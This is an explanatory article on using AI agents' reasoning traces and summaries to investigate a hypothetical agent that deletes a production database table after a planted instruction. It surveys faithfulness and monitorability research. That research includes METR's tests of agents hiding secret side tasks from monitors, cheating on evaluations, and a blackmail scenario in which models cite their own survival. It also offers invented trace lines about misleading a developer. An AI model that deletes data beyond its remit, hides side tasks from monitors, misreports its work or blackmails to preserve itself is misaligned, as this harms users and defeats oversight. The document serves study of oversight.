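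A useful request would identify the run precisely, so the shop should send the blocks exactly as it received them, with the response identifiers, times, account and complete requests. On Claude models with preserved thinking, the API accepts a block only if the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged, so a block cut out of its log may be of little use even to the shop's own agent.

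### Running the model on the shop's own server

The web shop would avoid most of these difficulties if it ran an open-weight model such as gpt-oss on its own hardware. If its software saved the trace, the shop could search it for the word "production" minutes after the deletion, without requesting a key or interpreting a summary. It could also keep the exact model for later tests, whereas a provider may retire a hosted one.

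The logs would need better protection than encrypted blocks do, because anyone who broke in could read the customer data and passwords in them. If the shop rented an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company would decide whether to pass the trace on.

A plain-text log might be worse for the people harmed by the agent, because the shop may be liable for what happened and can edit the log or delete an embarrassing paragraph. With an encrypted block, the deployer can withhold the reasoning but cannot easily rewrite it, because Anthropic's API uses the signature to verify that Claude wrote it. A shop that runs its own model would have to build an equivalent safeguard, for example by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry to an outside party as the agent works. An entry that was changed later would no longer match its fingerprint.

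## What do reasoning summaries leave out?

Many deployers can read an agent's reasoning only as a summary. At Anthropic, a separate model writes this summary. The reasoning model does not receive it, so it cannot correct mistakes in it. Anthropic says that summarising "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. A developer watching an agent work wants to know roughly what it is doing, while an investigator may need a brief expression of doubt that the developer would skip.

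Anthropic also wants the summary to arrive quickly. Customers can receive it piece by piece, so the summarising model probably condenses the early reasoning before Claude has written the rest. It would then process a remark about two unlabelled database addresses without access to the text, a few hundred words later, where the agent deletes a table. Someone summarising the trace after the accident would start from the deletion and look for everything that led to it.

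Customers have some control over how detailed the summaries are. The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide describes a "concise" and a "detailed" summariser, and an "auto" setting that picks the most detailed one available for the model. A deployer that may later need the record should choose "auto". Developers can also set how much Gemini thinks, but Google applies that setting to the raw thoughts and not to the summaries, so a higher setting may produce a longer trace without a longer summary.

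In summaries from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. If anyone saved summaries from the PocketOS run, which used Opus 4.6, they would be most detailed at the start, where Claude typically restates the task, and less detailed towards the end, where it is more likely to choose an action.

Providers can change their summarising method at any time. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, warns that the prompt given to the summarising model may change. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* carried a similar warning in October 2025. If an agent's summaries contain doubts in September but none in October, the agent may have become more confident, or Anthropic may have told the summariser to be briefer.

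Some summaries seem to leave out very little. In Anthropic's example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the summary keeps all three divisions. In OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions the idea of adding a hint of Paris's charm, which the model then dropped from its answer, "The capital of France is Paris." But both questions are short and harmless, and the providers picked them for their manuals.

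### The missing text in the web shop's log

The summary in the web shop's log condenses about 300 words of reasoning into 12: "Finishing the clean-up. The orders table looks unused, so I'll remove it." The missing text could include any of the following invented passages.

| Kind of loss | Passage in the raw trace | What the shop would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A step | "The notes file lists orders for removal, so I'll look for it at the second address too." | The planted line probably played a part |
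| An abandoned option | "I could rename the table and keep the data. Dropping it is quicker." | The agent had considered a reversible alternative |
| A doubt | "Probably the test database, though the rows are all from today." | The agent acted on a guess it could have checked |
| The order of thoughts | "I'll drop orders. Is anything using it? Doesn't look like it." | The agent wrote down its reason after its decision |
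| A remark about a rule | "Changes to production need a person's approval." | The agent had the rule in view |
| A remark about being tested | "Unlabelled databases and an odd note. This looks like an evaluation, so the data won't be real." | The agent may have treated real orders as props in a test |
| Wording that shows intent | "If I report it as an unused table, nobody will ask." | The agent planned to mislead the developer |

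A summariser could leave out any of these without writing anything false, and some are easy to lose. Cutting the word "probably" turns a guess into a plain statement. A dull step, such as copying an address from a settings file, may have mattered more than a confident paragraph about tidying up. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important reasoning steps appear with how much they contribute to the output. As its title suggests, the two can differ, and a summariser can judge only how important a step appears.

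Remarks about rules are at extra risk of being left out, because they can reveal the developer's private instructions to users. A summariser built on OpenAI's guidance for gpt-oss could reasonably cut the sentence about a person's approval. The shop wrote the rule, so it doesn't need to be hidden from the shop, but the shop may receive the same summary that its users would see. It is unclear whether the summariser for OpenAI's hosted models filters out rules this way.

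Sometimes the whole summary is missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that they had requested detailed summaries and received empty ones. A reply said this happened more often in long conversations, especially when the model called tools before writing its final text, which is how most agents work. It added that OpenAI had reversed the change responsible, but several customers answered that the problem persisted. JD42 made a similar complaint in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. These reports are scattered and don't include a failure rate.

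An empty summary can also be normal. Google says, for example, that reasoning about images may have no text summary. Newer Claude models write fewer progress updates during long chains of tool calls, so an investigator can't rely on those updates to make up for a missing summary.

### Distortion

An omission leaves every sentence of the summary true to the trace, whereas a distortion adds something that the trace does not contain. Suppose the agent wrote "probably the test database" and the summariser turned this into "I confirmed that this is the test database." The shop would then investigate the wrong cause, a faulty check that the agent never made, whereas an omission would have left it uncertain about the cause.

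Reordering can have the same effect. In the table's fourth row, the agent decides to drop a database table and then asks whether anything uses it. The summary, "looks unused, so I'll remove it", takes both thoughts from the trace but reverses their order and adds the word "so", which presents the second thought as the reason for the first.

The action log can expose some distortions. If the summary mentions a check but the log contains no command that could have performed it, the shop would know that something was wrong, but not whether the summariser invented the check or the agent falsely claimed it in the raw trace. The agent would need fixing if it had made the false claim, whereas a summariser's error would only make the evidence unreliable.

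Language models do distort texts when they summarise them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined 5,640 pieces of reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced before summarising 940 texts or claims, each with and without a system prompt. Another model sorted the reasoning by how it treated the source. In one category, the model plans a faithful summary in its reasoning but then writes one that departs from the source. Even someone who could read that reasoning would get no warning of the distortion.

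*Emergent Unfaithfulness* attributes unfaithful summaries to alignment training, which teaches models to behave acceptably. If that is right, the parts of a reasoning trace that investigators most want to see are also the most likely to be distorted, because a summariser trained this way may soften a sentence such as "nobody will ask." However, the experiment used ordinary summarising tasks and did not test the models that providers use to summarise reasoning. Providers may have trained or instructed those models to avoid this problem.

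When a newer Claude model reaches a length limit soon after a tool call, its last block may read "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished." This is a stock sentence added to mark unfinished work, but an investigator who doesn't recognise it might quote it as the agent's last thought.

### Summaries and raw traces compared

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that hidden reasoning traces were more detailed than the summaries providers return. The test problems, which included contest mathematics and programming, may not represent agent work, in which a model reasons between tool calls and deals with files, permissions and instructions. The amount of detail is also a crude measure, because a summariser could cut four-fifths of a repetitive trace without losing any of the reasons in it, or lose the only mention of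 production by cutting a tenth.

It is more useful to know whether a reader can still catch an agent misbehaving. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) comes closest to answering this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave each agent one of six ordinary main tasks, such as finding out how many people voted in an Austrian election. It also gave the agent one of nine side tasks to carry out discreetly, such as installing a package with a known security hole.

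METR then gave the transcript to another model, the monitor, along with the main task but not the secret side task. The monitor estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something other than the main task. METR set the threshold so that each monitor would wrongly flag 5% of runs with no side task. It then measured how often each monitor caught agents that had completed their side task, and averaged the results.

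OpenAI let METR use GPT-5's raw traces. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries.

| Agent | Reasoning text available | Caught without it | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Raw trace | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 72% | 78% |

These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026. The list of findings at the top of its post still contains an older claim that raw traces raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by over 50 points. The corrected gain is 28 points, compared with six for Claude's summaries.

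METR points out that the monitors already caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning, which left less room for improvement. That may not explain the whole difference. Raw traces cut the miss rate for GPT-5 by more than half, from 48% of runs to 20%, while summaries cut it for Claude by only about a fifth, from 28% to 22%.

Still, this is weak evidence against summaries. GPT-5 and Claude are different models, and METR warns that their results are not directly comparable, partly because it could not include the same runs for both. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning. Some confidence intervals for individual pairs of agent and monitor also spanned about 50 points, so a gain of six points could easily be noise. Summaries probably help less than raw traces, but METR's figures don't show by how much.

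One of METR's transcripts shows why the wording of the reasoning matters. OpenAI's o3-pro had to coax a password out of a small language model and, as its secret side task, copy the phrase "password is ladybird dragon slug" into a file. It tried the phrase on the small model as if guessing, then saved it in the file under "Candidate passphrases". All the monitors gave this run a low suspicion score, and some judged it reasonable debugging. A summary such as "trying another passphrase and noting it down" would have been accurate but would probably have fooled them too. To detect the side task, the monitors would have needed a sentence about why the agent chose that phrase.

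An investigator needs even more information than a monitor does. METR's monitors only had to notice that something was wrong, but the web shop already knows its table is gone and wants to know why. The sentence "I'll remove the orders table" might alert a monitor in time, but it gives no reason for the deletion.

METR has also used GPT-5's reasoning to check whether the model was underperforming on purpose during tests. This is hard to tell from actions alone, because a model that fails a task deliberately can look just like one that can't do it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. Evaluators who had only a summary of the reasoning could find evidence of deliberate failure only if the summariser had recognised the relevant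 remark and kept it.

A cleaner experiment would show the same monitors the same runs twice, once with the raw trace and once with the provider's summary. Providers could easily do this with their own models. Outsiders could approximate it with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and their own summariser, but they would not be testing the summaries that customers receive.

Hidden traces also limit research on newer models. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its models with that of other companies' models, it chose three that give access to the full trace. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out before Anthropic switched to summaries. The others were Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model from DeepSeek's R1 family.

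### The case for summaries

Raw traces can be too long for a monitor model to read. In METR's experiment, some transcripts did not fit into the monitor's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Transcripts were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 23% of runs and for DeepSeek R1 in 8.7%, but for the other monitors in less than 4%. Most of these transcripts came from agents whose reasoning was visible. METR counted each failure as though the monitor had found nothing suspicious, so for the weakest monitors the extra text could hurt detection more than it helped.

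Newer models can read more text at once, but agents now also run for longer. Summarising the reasoning shortens transcripts, but some are still too long for a model to read at once. Runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with summarised reasoning were one of the two groups that exceeded the limit most often. METR planned to split long transcripts into pieces instead, which keeps all the text but may separate a remark from the action it explains.

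Raw traces can also be hard to read because models write them while working on a problem and may leave sentences unfinished or repeat themselves. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites the view of Levy and colleagues (2025) that a trace is best considered an "externalized computational state" rather than a text that communicates information. It also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues (2026) that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Cutting what they write after that point may lose little, and may even keep readers from mistaking it for real deliberation.

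There is some evidence that shorter reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models that developers had trained to reason more briefly. Faithfulness mostly fell, but monitorability mostly remained. In one test, a monitor that read only the trace had to judge whether changing the model's input had changed its answer. By analogy, a good summary might still alert the web shop to a problem but omit some of the reasons for it.

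However, the analogy is loose because those models learned to write less themselves, whereas a summariser shortens a finished text without information about which parts the model relied on. OpenAI's results also suggest the opposite, since its models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

Most of the objections to summaries no longer apply if the reader can also open the raw trace. An investigator with tens of thousands of tokens to read could use the summaries to find the steps just before the deletion, then read those steps in full. If the provider's summaries are too thin, the investigator could have another model write a more detailed digest focused on doubts, rules and mentions of production. That digest might contain mistakes too, but the investigator could check it against the original wording.

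## Does the raw trace state what caused the action?

Suppose the provider gives the web shop the full raw trace for the step in which the agent deleted the "orders" table. In it the agent wrote, "The second address must be the test database. These orders look like sample data, so I can drop the table." The shop would conclude that the agent had mistaken one system for the other. That conclusion holds only if the trace is faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on.

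An agent relies on a reason when that reason helps cause its action. If the agent relied on the rows looking like sample data, rows that looked real should have made the deletion less likely. A trace can fail to identify such a cause in three ways.

| Failure | In the web shop's case | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted cause | The planted line in the notes file led the agent to the table, but the trace never mentions it | Take the line out of the file and see whether the agent still deletes the table |
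| Idle reason | The trace cites the sample data, but the agent would have dropped the table whatever the rows looked like | Change that sentence in the trace and see whether the action changes |
| Late reasoning | The model had settled on the deletion before it wrote anything | Make the agent act without writing, and see whether it does the same |

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more formal version. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and set three requirements:

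- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has only the trace can predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Once a reader has the trace, the prompt gives no further help in predicting the answer. An omitted cause breaks this requirement.
- **Necessity:** changing C changes A. Late reasoning breaks this requirement for the whole trace, and an idle reason breaks it for one sentence.

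A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. The web shop's trace is sufficient, since anyone who read it would expect the deletion, and this is why it sounds convincing. Testing necessity requires altering the trace and watching what the model does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives an example from driving, in which a model's trace contains a plan to keep to the lane and a researcher replaces it with a right turn. The planned path should then turn right, and if the car stays in its lane instead, the trace was not controlling it.

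### The hint experiment

Researchers usually look for omitted causes by planting one themselves. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that favours another option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is A".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to A.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge that the model used the hint.

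Only the hint differs between the two runs, so the hint must have caused the switch, unless random variation did. The researchers therefore know one true cause in advance and can check whether the trace states it, but an investigator has no known cause to check the trace against.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where one had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

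Young then ran the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions on school, university and graduate subjects. Besides the professor, the hints included a claim that the model had chosen the suggested answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, a remark about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. With these five hints, the models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. A sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked.

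Claude Sonnet 4 read the traces and judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
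| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

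Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the traces, and the phrase search found one in 82.6%. The gap was largest for the professor, at 53.9% and 97.3%. The phrase search counted any trace with words such as "the professor believes", while Claude had to decide whether the model relied on the professor or merely mentioned him. Two people reading an agent's trace after an accident could easily disagree in the same way.

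DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a more generous judge. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models by an automated research system at Redwood Research, supports the explanation about the judge. R1's traces looked far more faithful than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, but the result was close to Anthropic's when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces. The replication also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, a difference it leaves unexplained. None of these percentages is a fixed property of a model.

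Acknowledgment rates differed by type of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 counted models as acknowledging the unauthorized answer in 79.4% of cases and the grader's expected answer in 77.7%, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Models seem more willing to write about something that looks like cheating than about going along with somebody. If agents behave similarly, an investigator is more likely to find a mention of using a stolen password in the trace than a mention of deferring too much to a colleague's note.

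Models also leave out hints more often when the hint is right. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found this in all thirty models. The median gap was 34 points, or 19 after excluding questions that the models sometimes got right without help. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A plausible reason is that a model can find a proper argument for a correct answer and then has no need to mention the hint. The web shop's planted line asked for something that looked like part of a clean-up, so the agent could have found plausible reasons for it too.

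Anthropic has said in its models' system cards that hint tests no longer work because recent Claude models hardly use the hints. In the replication, every Claude model tested still followed them, though less often than the older models did. How faithful the newest hosted models are could not be determined. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them, but the judge had only summaries of their reasoning. The models may have left the hints out of the trace, or the summariser may have cut them.

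These studies do give one strong reason to obtain the raw trace. Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces and none of the answers. A word search is crude, but the gap is so wide that a better method would probably still find one. An investigator who has only the agent's final message is therefore much worse off than one who also has the trace, even though the trace is incomplete.

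### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A model's computation runs through many parallel paths, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. When they ran the hint test on three small models, it labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those same traces, including one that made the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

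They also sampled each question 128 times to see whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares next to the right options, extra attempts made little difference. Some causes are therefore left out of a trace by chance, but others are hardly ever mentioned even with repeated sampling.

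The objection is a fair defence of reasoning traces in general, but it doesn't help the web shop much, because the accident left only one trace. If the planted line caused the deletion and that trace doesn't mention it, the shop will miss the cause unless somebody can rerun the agent, whether the trace is called "unfaithful" or "incomplete".

A cause that the trace never mentions can still affect what the trace says. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a hint had swayed a small DeepSeek model and chose one trace for each that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of the trace into a fresh prompt that had no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with longer openings. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This effect usually built up over many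 sentences, because the hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which these models often use when they start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

Every reason stated in a trace like this may have contributed to the action, but the trace doesn't show why the model came up with those reasons and not others. Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B screened job applicants. The applicant's name changed which arguments the model wrote down, and those arguments influenced the decision, but models virtually never mention such bias. In the web shop's trace, the equivalent might be a check that the agent would normally have made but didn't make this time, which no one could detect by reading that trace alone.

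### Removing and changing the reasoning

Researchers look for idle reasons and late reasoning by altering the trace. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of removals that changed it "necessity". They also showed the model each sentence alone and counted how often one sentence was enough to recover the answer. The final score is necessity × (1 − the share of sentences that were enough alone), so it is high only if the answer needs several steps together.

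One of their examples is the film review "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to classify it as negative, and removing any one of them did not change its answer. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps, and removing either the one about "very, very" or the one noting that there were no positive words changed its answer to positive.

The models differed widely in how often removing a reasoning step changed their answer. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88% of removals on both film reviews and school mathematics, for a score of about 0.86 on each. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer after 36% of removals on reviews and 93% on mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 15% on reviews and 5% on mathematics. On 486 medical questions, removing a step changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time.

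Anthropic and OpenAI don't return raw traces, so Basu and Chakraborty must have removed sentences from the visible output. Their results for these companies' models therefore concern the explanations given to users. The hidden traces may behave differently, so it may be wrong to call Claude's reasoning decorative.

Removing one sentence at a time can also hide a model's reliance on its trace, because if the trace makes the same point twice, each mention looks unnecessary. In mathematics, Kimi K2.5 changed its answer after only 1% of removals, yet its accuracy fell from 96% to 2% without any written steps. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the specific steps are arbitrary, but repetition could explain part of the result. A high rate of changed answers can mislead as well. A model that changes its answer about "very, very slow" when one sentence is missing certainly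 uses its text, but it may partly be reacting to the gap.

Macar and colleagues found another reason to distrust edits made by hand. Inserting sentences they had written or copied from elsewhere into a trace had little effect. The effects were much larger when they had the model regenerate its own text until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning. Models tend to ignore or correct text that doesn't fit what came before, so a hand edit that has little effect doesn't prove that the original sentence had no influence on the action.

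Three models appear in both this study and Young's.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, in Young's test | Removals that changed the answer, film reviews | Removals that changed the answer, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version in the removal test) | 74.8% | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 37.1% | 28.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B does best on one test and worst on the other. Both results are possible because a model can readily mention an outside influence and still not depend on any particular sentence it writes. A provider could therefore truthfully describe the same model as very faithful or hardly faithful at all, depending on the test. An investigator who is offered a faithfulness score should ask which failure it measures.

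Jia and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on the prompt and how much on the trace, to try to avoid needing a separate test for every kind of failure. They checked their measures on two models that differ clearly on the hint test. On graduate science questions where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Most of the measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but one necessity measure, which compared the model's answers with and without access to its trace, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. The measures that Jia and colleagues trust most also require the model's internal weights, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

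The task matters too. Basu and Chakraborty found that Claude Opus changed its answer after 3% of removals when made-up film reviews contained a single clue, and after 35% when they contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The web shop's agent also had conflicting clues: an unlabelled address, a job that concerned the test system, and rows dated that day. If the agent weighed them in its trace, that passage probably mattered more than a confident sentence about an obvious case would have.

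### METR's reply

In these experiments, a model that reads the hint "the answer is A" can copy the letter without any reasoning, so there is little reason to expect the trace to mention the hint. In August 2025, METR studied questions that the models could not answer without a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the trace that it was using one.

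Korbak and colleagues make the same argument about long chains of steps, but here an experiment supports it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) also describes research in which answers depended more on the written steps when the problem needed more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason, while model size mattered less. DeepSeek-R1's results in the removal test are consistent with this, with far higher necessity in mathematics than in film reviews.

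METR's result is encouraging for investigators of complicated attacks, because an agent that has to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and work around a defence will probably leave much of its plan in its trace. METR also concluded that the models that cheated in its evaluations knew users did not want them to. Evidence of such knowledge would distinguish a deliberate violation from a mistake.

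However, detecting that a model used a clue is easier than establishing why it acted. Much of what an investigator wants to know also concerns steps that are easy for the model, such as obeying a line in a file. The web shop therefore can't conclude from METR's finding that an agent that obeyed the line would have mentioned it.

### From quiz questions to agents

Almost all of these figures come from questions with a fixed set of answers, so Young's 69.7% does not mean that the web shop's trace has a 30% chance of omitting the cause. An agent chooses among thousands of possible commands, takes in text from files and websites, and builds on what it wrote earlier. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues that methods designed for single answers are insufficient for agents, whose reasoning stores beliefs that guide later steps. A wrong belief can spread through a long run before it causes a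 harmful action. People are analysing agents' traces after the event anyway, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes, although how far such traces can serve as records of reasoning is still an open question.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes the agent experiment closest to the web shop's accident. The agent had to move every unlocked log file into an archive and never touch a locked one. It was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% with reasoning. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

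Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a particular file was locked at the start, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, but it moved the file in 43 when given its reasoning for the unlocked version. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same swap. In these cases the agents acted on the reasoning even though the history contradicted it, which is strong evidence that the reasoning influenced their actions.

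When the file's lock had changed once since the start, the swap still redirected Qwen3-8B in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with four when the model had its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the count rose only from seven to 12 of 303 pairs. So two models from the same developer can depend on their traces to different degrees, even when doing nearly the same task.

In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences that said whether the file was locked and left the rest of the reasoning alone. This changed what the agent did in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the plan at the end of the trace rather than the statement of fact that appeared to justify it. In the web shop's trace, the deletion may similarly have depended more on "so I can drop the table" than on "this must be the test database". The statement about the test database could still have led the model to write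 that plan, but its presence in the trace doesn't prove that it did.

Correct information did not guarantee correct behaviour either. Mouseli and Moayedi gave agents that were not reasoning an accurate table of every lock directly before the command. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% with its own reasoning. So an investigator who finds the word "production" in a file the agent had open cannot infer that the agent took it into account.

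The cause can also come several steps earlier. In another test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. Qwen3-8B, acting without fresh reasoning, moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its old notes were still in the prompt, and in 10 when they were not. The final step's trace would have been empty, and the explanation would have been in an earlier note.

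Mouseli and Moayedi used small models in a tiny file system and did not test whether a reader of the traces could have predicted the violations. Other experiments also find that agents follow altered reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted plausible but wrong reasons into a model's choices in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and the original model took the wrong action in 81.75% of cases. After training meant to improve its judgment, it did so in only 28.25%. The test cannot show whether the trained model relied less on the inserted text or read it and spotted the error. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agents that inherited late steps from a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time in some environments. But those steps included actions as well as thoughts, so the reasoning may not explain the low success rate.

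For omitted causes, the evidence on agents is less encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also included identically worded signs of the user's own views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a set of emails. When an answer followed the user's views, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it.

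All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the signs came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated them outright. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

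The web shop's planted line reached the agent this way, in a file that it had opened with a tool. Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not commands, and wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it, so the result may not carry over to prompt injection. The money-transfer trace that Korbak and colleagues cite is a counterexample. Still, if the pattern holds, the lack of any mention of a planted instruction in the trace is weakest as evidence when the shop most needs to rule out an attacker. Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for the influence of the user's views, with and without the trace. The trace detectably helped only when the signs of those views were in the user's message.

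An agent can write a warning in its trace and then disregard it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases in which an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. It searches for set phrases, so it can miss warnings worded differently. In the web shop case, a sentence such as "this is production and I should ask first" would show that the rule appeared in the model's reasoning and did not stop it, but would not show what outweighed the rule.

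A stated motive may be the least reliable part of a trace. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which an agent can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Models that do so often write about their own survival, for example "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and an investigator looking for a motive would probably quote such a line. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and regenerated the text from each sentence onward 100 times. Models tend to bring back a removed idea, so the researchers repeated the removal until it stayed out. The sentences about survival disappeared for good after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail. The sentences in which the model planned the threat had a larger effect.

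## Can training or the model itself make the trace less informative?

How much an investigator can learn from a trace depends partly on how the provider trained the model. Two models could delete the same table for the same reason, and one might write "this is production, but I'll drop it anyway" while the other writes nothing. Training can cause this difference, deliberately or by accident. Some recent models can also leave things out of their reasoning when told to.

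### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect or predict a behaviour from the trace, so it depends on the reader as well as the model. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a trace in French, which may be perfectly faithful but is useless to a monitor that can't understand it. They argue that most practical purposes don't require proof that a trace is faithful.

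Their study, from OpenAI, uses three kinds of test. In intervention tests, as in the hint experiments, the researchers change something in the input, check that the model's behaviour changes, and ask a monitor whether the trace shows the influence. Process tests use problems with very few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor looks for that theorem in the trace. Outcome tests use situations where the result reveals the behaviour. For example, if the model's code passes every check on an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated. In one such trace the model wrote that its plan was "arguably cheating", and in another it cheated without comment.

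The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of rule-breaking deletions and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. Unlike simple accuracy, the score does not change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another, so researchers can use it to compare models.

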